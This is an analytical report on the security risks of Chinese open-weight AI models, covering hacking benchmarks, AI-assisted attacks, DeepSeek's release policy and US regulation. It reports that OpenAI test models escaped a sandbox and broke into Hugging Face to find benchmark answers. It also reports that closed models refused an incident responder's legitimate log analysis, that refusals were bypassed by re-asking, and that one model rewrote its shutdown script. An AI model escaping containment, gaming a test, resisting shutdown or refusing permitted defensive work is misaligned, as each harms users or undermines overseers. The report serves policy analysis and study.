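Token counts measure how much a model is used, not how many people use it. One company that runs coding agents all night can use more tokens than thousands of people who each ask a few questions, and cheap models attract such heavy use. The ranking also leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and copies that people run on their own machines, which are the hardest to monitor. The ranking is good evidence that Chinese models are popular with developers who compare their options, but it doesn't show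 that most AI users choose them, or how much of the use is harmful.

The ranking helps in interpreting reports of misuse. If people use Chinese models for much of their ordinary work on marketplaces like this one, criminals are likely to use them often too, even if they ignore safeguards when choosing a model.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Marginal risk also depends on how capable the model is, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

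The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. It also tested the models on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack it later used on Kimi K3. It then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
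|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Network attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2, the open-weight model most capable at hacking at the time, better than it fits DeepSeek's model. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from a small number of simulated networks. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so the comparison also provides limited evidence about the most dangerous skills. However, the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which probably makes the lag look slightly longer than it is.

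Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. A software company with access to the best closed model can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model with the same skill. The July estimate compared open-weight models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before two much stronger models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, appeared in April. UK AISI warned that it couldn't predict whether open-weight models would catch up with those as quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched a closed model five months older, which suggests that they can.

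KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (December 2026) reports that two AI models have since solved Zero Energy, the simulated network that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could solve. If downloadable models stay as far behind the leading models as they are now, one may be able to do this by the middle of 2027.

### Attacks with open-weight models

Until recently, there was little sign of this in the number of real attacks. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

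By November that had changed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It blamed software frameworks that turn a language model into a hacking agent, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell illicit access to models that attackers can't or don't want to buy directly, so the NCSC's explanation covers closed models as well as open ones.

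The NCSC also said that the frameworks exploit familiar weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability, but they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least for now, and ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. On this account, the added risk so far comes mainly from more numerous and cheaper attacks, which is still serious for an organisation that has left an old password or a forgotten server exposed.

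The most detailed evidence about particular models concerns Artex, the framework the NCSC considers most prominent. A Chinese security engineer published it in the summer of 2026, saying it was for authorised testing. The engineer withdrew it in October after criminals had used it, but copies still circulate. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) links it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Some intrusions took less than three hours from the choice of target to privileged access.

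Artex runs on a model that the user connects to it, which can be Claude or GPT as well as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi. In the attackers' copies that researchers examined, Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models appeared far more often than any others. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of capabilities, their relatively low cost, and their lack of observable guardrails when a user presents the work as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

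This is the best evidence that weak safeguards in a Chinese model have made real attacks easier. It fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but accepted exploit work with no stated malicious purpose. But only one of the FBI's three reasons concerns safeguards, and price could explain a lot. In UK AISI's network test, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as Claude, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. Some attackers may also use DeepSeek because it is the model they know.

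It is also unclear how much the open release of the weights contributed. Artex can connect to models hosted by outside providers, so an attacker can use DeepSeek's models without downloading anything. If the attack was run this way, the provider could have screened the requests or closed the account, and the problem was a missing or ineffective filter on the service rather than the published weights.

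If DeepSeek's models disappeared, most of these attackers could switch to Kimi or GLM, so any one of these models probably adds little risk. Having several cheap, capable and compliant models adds more risk, because without them attackers would have to pay more, accept a weaker model or keep evading a closed provider's bans.

In June 2026, a week after the release of GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Users reportedly only had to say they wanted to protect their company from password-guessing attacks. These discussions are evidence of interest in the model, but not of successful attacks. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malware that researchers had found in real use weren't very good.

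### Attacks with closed American models

Attackers have also done serious damage with closed models. In an operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group backed by the Chinese state had Claude carry out 80% to 90% of the work in each intrusion, according to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per target. The group presumably had easy access to Chinese models but chose an American one, probably because it was better at the job.

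Claude's help was also unreliable. ICAEW, the British accountancy body, notes that Anthropic admitted its chatbot invented usernames and passwords and claimed to have extracted secrets that were already public. Such errors slow an attacker down, but they are a defect rather than a safeguard, and developers are working to remove them.

The published cases don't reliably show how misuse divides between open and closed models. Anthropic could describe this operation because it monitors Claude, but nobody monitors private copies of downloaded models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says Anthropic's misuse data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because skilled attackers may deliberately choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. Researchers could study Artex partly because many of its users left their control panels open to the internet, which more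 careful attackers don't do.

The provider of a closed model can also ban the attackers it catches, which slows them down even if they come back through a reseller. So similar numbers of known cases wouldn't mean that open and closed models were equally risky.

### What AI adds for a novice in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment that measures marginal risk in biology fairly directly. In a real laboratory, 153 people with little lab experience attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic code. A random half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet, which is the "ordinary search" part of the baseline.

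Access to AI made no significant difference to the share of people who completed the core tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group. Only nine people completed them in total, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

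The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. Much laboratory work depends on practised manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply whether or not it refuses requests.

Earlier British research found a much larger effect on written plans. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who used only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would have been 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 1.18, a success rate of 54%. The two results are compatible, because writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out.

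Neither result is strong evidence about the models of late 2026. The trial's models are now well over a year old. By late 2025, AISI found that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to solve problems in laboratory work, which is where beginners get stuck. That figure compares answers rather than finished experiments, so only another laboratory trial could show how much the improvement matters in practice. A trial of novices also can't show how much AI helps a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills.

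For open-weight models, the trial's result is reassuring mainly about earlier ones. The *Trends Report* puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so by early 2026 people could probably download models about as capable as those in the trial. Today's downloadable models are more capable, and nobody can withdraw them if a new trial finds a large effect.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

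Refusals also have a downside, and the clearest example is a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased prototype.

The models got online through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for managing software packages, and searched Hugging Face's datasets for the test's answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from July 9 to 13. The models operated from a computer that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured. They tried about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

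Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets and run its own code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that it had tampered with the models and datasets that the public downloads.

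Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort real warnings from background noise, detected the attack. To work out what the attacker had done, the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading closed models through their commercial services. The requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, and were blocked by the providers' guardrails, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they had refused "a large part" of the work.

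Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would usually expect. The log and the stolen credentials in it never left the company's systems.

At that point nobody knew whose models were responsible. After the disclosure on July 16, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised on July 20 that its own models were responsible, when it asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials and learned that the company had already revoked them.

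Commentators have overstated what this case shows. In Hugging Face's account, the company's own monitoring detected the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 then analysed the log, yet an opinion article by Wei (2026) is headlined *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*. The case also does not show that GLM-5.2 has no safeguards, since reading an attacker's log is legitimate work that a model with good judgement should accept. Any open-weight model allows the data to be kept in-house, so an American one such as gpt-oss would have offered the same advantage if it was capable enough.

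### What refusals cost defenders and researchers

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded from the incident that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). This is an argument from marginal risk: if an attacker can download GLM-5.2, a refusal by Claude protects nobody and hinders the defender.

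The argument works for tasks that GLM-5.2 does as well as the best closed models, which may include reading attack logs, but not for tasks that only the closed models can do. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, so removing the guardrails from the strongest American models would give attackers hacking skills that downloadable models don't yet have. Defenders would also lose the time to prepare that the lag gives them.

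Guardrails can also waste that preparation time. A more capable closed model helps defenders only if it will do what they ask, and one that refuses to read malicious code is of limited use to someone trying to stop it. The request alone doesn't show whether it came from a security team or a thief, so a provider that wanted to allow only the security team's requests would need to know who the customer is.

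Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders in the middle of an attack can't have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious code. Delangue has an interest in this view because his business depends on open models. In its written account, which is milder, the company says the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

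The refusals were a modest setback for Hugging Face because it has its own servers and staff who know every major open-weight model. A hospital or small firm that met the same refusals would have lost more time and might have had no substitute ready. How often defenders meet such refusals is unknown, and one incident can't show whether the guardrails stop more attackers than defenders.

Besides refusals, defenders face a problem that more permissive models wouldn't solve. The NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually try again, but a defender whose agent shuts down the wrong server has harmed their own organisation.

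Academic researchers face the same obstacle outside emergencies. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open-weight models are an alternative for them, and are improving quickly. Part of the demand for models with few refusals therefore comes from people trying to make software safer.

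## What can be controlled before and after release

Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Z.ai had published the weights a few weeks earlier. Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can keep the model from everyone else. Afterwards, the licence, the sites that host the files, the cloud companies that rent out chips and the organisations that run the model can each limit some uses, but none can take a copy away from someone who already has it.

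### The decision to publish weights

The developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, although its government may be able to overrule it. DeepSeek used to tell users that it published "all model weights" under the MIT licence, which allows people to use, alter and sell copies with almost no conditions. On December 3, 2026, the company published a summary of a new risk policy. DeepSeek remains committed to open weights, but under the policy it might withhold the weights of its most capable models.

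DeepSeek now approves its online service and its downloadable weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). A model may be safe enough to offer online, where DeepSeek can filter requests and close accounts, but not safe enough to release for download.

Before either kind of release, DeepSeek tests the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists three questions for each area: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the protections available in that release channel reduce the risk enough. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it must also test the model without service-level filters. This rule is sensible because Concordia AI had found a week earlier that V4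 Pro rewrote its shutdown script more than three times as often without guardrails.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones.

| Tier | The model's capability in a risk area | Before DeepSeek can publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, protective measures and approval by the ethics committee |
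| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework covers where a model is deployed, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do.

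Each risk area gets its own tier, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. A model that is exceptional at hacking therefore faces scrutiny even if it is mediocre overall.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). They come from the company's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts.

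#### An imaginary model in the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and compares its scores with those of competing models. The numbers here are invented, and a real decision would involve more than scores.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 80 | 60 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 55 | 75 | 45 | L1 |
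| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 70 | 58 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 35 | L1 |

DeepSeek can offer the model on its website once it judges that the website's filters reduce the risk enough. Publishing the weights takes longer because of the L2 rating for cyberattacks. Testers switch off the filters and repeat the tests in all four areas, and staff assess how close the model comes to the red line for cyberattacks.

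Cheng (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek must also put protective measures in place, preferably ones that still work after release. Refusal training would count as one, though users can remove it. The company must consider releasing the model in stages, perhaps to security firms first, and the committee must give explicit approval.

If DeepSeek decides the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

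If the model had scored 80 for cyberattacks, it would have been in L3. DeepSeek could then have published the weights only if its analysis showed a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

#### Tiers that move with competitors

If Moonshot publishes a model that scores 65 for cyberattacks while DeepSeek's committee is still deliberating, DeepSeek's model drops to L1. The model is just as dangerous as before, but DeepSeek can now publish the weights without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

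The rule follows from the idea of marginal risk and shares its weakness: the total danger can keep growing even if each new model adds little. DeepSeek seems to be aware of this, since Cheng reports that it records a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. But the tier depends only on the comparison with other models.

The policy may therefore do little to restrain DeepSeek for now. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested, which suggests it would be rated L1 in all of them. The cheap Flash models that Artex's users preferred would probably be rated L1 too.

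If Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model at hacking, DeepSeek could treat a slightly weaker model as L1, even though Kimi can break into a defended simulated network. DeepSeek promises not to release any model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. That promise could stop such a model, but it depends entirely on the company's judgement.

#### Judgement instead of fixed limits

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. Without fixed limits, a model's tier can depend on which test is chosen. Fixed limits also have problems, because a benchmark can become outdated and developers can train models to do well on it.

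Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, would fall into different levels depending on the test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in software, it scored 84.5%, just ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. That score would put it in L3. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, well above Kimi K3's 32.2% but far below Mythos 5's 78%. That score would put it in L2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports both sets of scores, which come from Z.ai's own tests. A company eager to publish its model could argue, perhaps correctly, that ExploitBench is the better guide to real attacks.

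#### No outside enforcement

DeepSeek describes its AI systemic risk management policy as an internal framework, according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The company sets the tiers, does the analysis and chooses the committee, whose members include product and operations staff with commercial reasons to favour a release. DeepSeek requires the teams that test safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases, but both work for the company.

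In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) questions whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Several leading American companies have weakened their pledges to pause development, which gives some reason for doubt.

With each release, DeepSeek has to publish a statement of the risk areas it assessed, a summary of the results and its reasons for going ahead. Outsiders will easily notice if the statement is missing, but the summary may not contain enough evidence for them to judge whether the decision was sound.

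It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by December 4, the day after publication, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which gives no reason.

#### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai had already used this restraint temporarily. When it launched GLM-5.3, it sold access through its own service but withheld the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. The company was concerned that the model's hacking skill had grown more than it intended. Z.ai had rewarded the model during training for finding software flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them, with an ExploitBench score more than double GLM-5.2's.

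OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with near state-of-the-art hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. But the NCSC's later report of a rise in AI-assisted attacks gives his warning some support.

Z.ai published a smaller version of GLM-5.3, called GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence while the larger model's weights were still unavailable. Those weights later came out, and Concordia AI's November assessment includes GLM-5.3 among the open-weight models. Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get past.

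A short delay before a model can be downloaded gives software makers time to fix flaws and gives the developer a chance to find a serious problem. The model becomes safer only if the developer changes it during that time.

Guancha reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. If these measures work, an attacker who removes a model's refusals will gain less. But the models may also become worse at programming, which draws on much of the same knowledge as hacking.

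### China's debate about open weights

The Chinese government could impose restrictions that developers have so far adopted voluntarily. On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision to support open weights whatever the risks.

Webster disagrees. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. Xi next spoke about being aware of risks and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

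Openness has clear benefits for China. Companies around the world now build on Chinese models and may later buy Chinese cloud services. Publishing a capable model also helps a start-up attract investors and staff. Cheap Chinese models also threaten the prices American companies charge, which appeals to a government that resents American chip controls.

Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will restrict open models once dissidents can use them to organise. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor users. Running the most capable models privately at full capacity can also require hardware worth millions of dollars.

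A cyber threat to China's own interests seems a more likely trigger. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that open-weight models were getting close to posing the same hacking and biology risks as Claude Mythos. He thought China might then conclude, as the United States had, that such models were "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

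That prediction has now been partly tested. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and UK AISI found it about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Beijing did not stop the release. Officials may have considered the risk acceptable or not known how capable the model was. The recent caution at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Tencent could reflect government pressure, but no public evidence shows this, and the companies have their own reasons to avoid blame for a major attack.

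### What a licence can require

A developer that publishes weights can set conditions in a licence and sue anyone who breaks them. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets people use, alter and redistribute the model. But according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a company that sells access to AI models and has total revenue above $20 million over 12 months must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with users or revenue above certain thresholds must also carry branding.

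TechInformed notes that these conditions don't apply to internal use, where nobody outside the organisation has access to the model or its outputs. A bank could run Kimi K3 for its own staff without contacting Moonshot.

These conditions seem designed to protect Moonshot's business rather than the public. Moonshot could use the separate agreements to require large hosts to filter requests or check their customers' identities, but there is no sign that it does. Just Security raises a different concern, that an American cloud company might accept terms its customers never see.

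A licence can influence a large company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it will not deter a criminal gang that is already breaking more serious laws and is unlikely to disclose its use of the model to Moonshot.

DeepSeek's policy also relies partly on licences and acceptable-use terms that cover the dangers in its four risk areas. The MIT licence does not restrict harmful use, so DeepSeek would have to add separate terms or change the licence to bind people who download its models.

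### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Sites that distribute the weights, such as Hugging Face, can remove a model, require people to identify themselves before downloading it, or warn that someone has stripped out its refusals. These measures could deter casual users and make altered models harder to find, but they don't affect existing copies, which people can upload elsewhere.

DeepSeek's policy document is a small example of the problem. The company took it down within a day, but readers had already saved it and shared it on social media.

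The largest models are easier to download than to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, so most users have to rent it or buy access from a company that runs the model.

Cloud providers have power over how the largest models are used. A provider that sells access to Kimi K3 as a finished service can filter requests, ban customers or decline to offer the model. One that only rents out servers has less control, because it generally doesn't look at what its customers run.

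Providers have made limited use of this power. Just Security reports that only one major provider, Microsoft, has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves customers to assess them.

If some cloud providers were stricter, some attackers would probably move to more permissive ones, including in other countries. Cloud controls are also less effective for smaller models, which people can run on their own machines.

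### Organisations that run the model

An organisation that runs a downloaded model controls its own copy and can add whatever protection the developer left out. According to TechInformed, Britain's NCSC advises organisations to decide, before connecting an AI agent to real data, who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can switch it off. It also advises them to give the agent only the access it needs, through temporary credentials.

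These precautions help even if the model's own safeguards fail. Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent that sorts a company's email. If the agent can read messages but not send them, the attacker can't use it to send phishing emails to customers. The agent may still reveal what it has read, so the company also has to watch for unusual behaviour and limit what the agent can see.

Organisations should also test a model on the work they want it to do. According to Just Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A standard jailbreak test wouldn't detect this. Checking all AI-written code for flaws would be more likely to, and would also catch mistakes by American models.

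These measures protect an organisation and its customers. They do nothing about someone who runs the same model in order to attack them.

### What the United States can do

The American government can most easily regulate American developers. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is, in practice, licensing.

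It is hard to tell how the framework treats open weights, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information. Early access would be especially valuable for an open-weight model, because the government can't have the developer withdraw it after release. But a company such as Moonshot has little reason to join a voluntary American framework.

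Three proposals in Congress would create stronger powers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions.
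- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block a dangerous model, but it would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.

None of the three is law. Opponents can reply that a power to block models would hold back American developers while leaving foreign models available. If a regulator blocked an open-weight model from OpenAI or Nvidia, users could download one from Z.ai, and no American order could recall it.

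This objection, like David Sacks's argument about guardrails, is serious for American models no more dangerous than the Chinese models people can already download, but it is much weaker for the strongest American models.

#### Keeping Chinese models out of government

Governments can also refuse to use Chinese models in their own work. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. A ban like this keeps officials from sending confidential information to a service in China.

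The weights are harder to exclude, because a contractor can run them on American servers as part of a product with a different name. Just Security points out that Cursor and Windsurf, two popular programming tools, have integrated Z.ai's models. Code that a start-up writes with one of these tools could end up in a defence contractor's software. A procurement ban would therefore need to cover suppliers' tools as well as the software officials use directly.

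#### The proposal to test and restrict Chinese models

The August 2026 Just Security article argues against both an immediate ban and inaction. A ban could not take back weights that have already been downloaded, and without published evidence it would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The article proposes that CAISI test Chinese models regularly and publish the results quickly, at a cost of about $60 million a year. Its author, a former State Department official, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months.

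NIST would use the evidence to write standards covering resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, as well as hidden backdoors and political bias. It can't make them binding, but cloud companies and large customers could adopt them, and federal agencies could then require them in contracts. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information became a condition for defence contractors in much the same way.

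The article's prediction that no Chinese model would come close to passing seems too confident. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried, and two Qwen models resisted known jailbreaks better than Claude did. Whether any of them passed would depend on where NIST set the limits, and a strict standard for jailbreaks would probably also exclude American models such as Grok 4.5.

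The final step would be restrictions under the Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology and services. The department could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China. There are two precedents:

- In June 2024 the department banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, partly because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services.
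- In January 2025 it restricted a whole category of technology, internet-connected cars with Chinese or Russian components.

The Kaspersky precedent applies more closely to a service that runs in China than to downloaded weights. Antivirus software has privileged access to a customer's computer, and its maker keeps updating it. A model that an American company runs on its own servers sends nothing to China, as the article acknowledges, and Moonshot can't change it remotely.

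Banning one developer would also leave plenty of alternatives. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models. A rule for the whole category would be harder to avoid, but unless it included exemptions, it would also cover models that did well in the government's tests.

Restrictions on hosting would work best against risks to the people who use a model, such as hijacked agents, insecure code and political bias, because law-abiding companies would comply. They would do much less to stop hackers, who could use a private copy or a foreign host. To keep a new Chinese model away from hackers altogether, Washington would have to persuade the developer or Beijing not to publish the weights, or prevent the developer from building it. The Just Security article favours preventing development, through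 tighter chip controls and sanctions on companies that copy American models.
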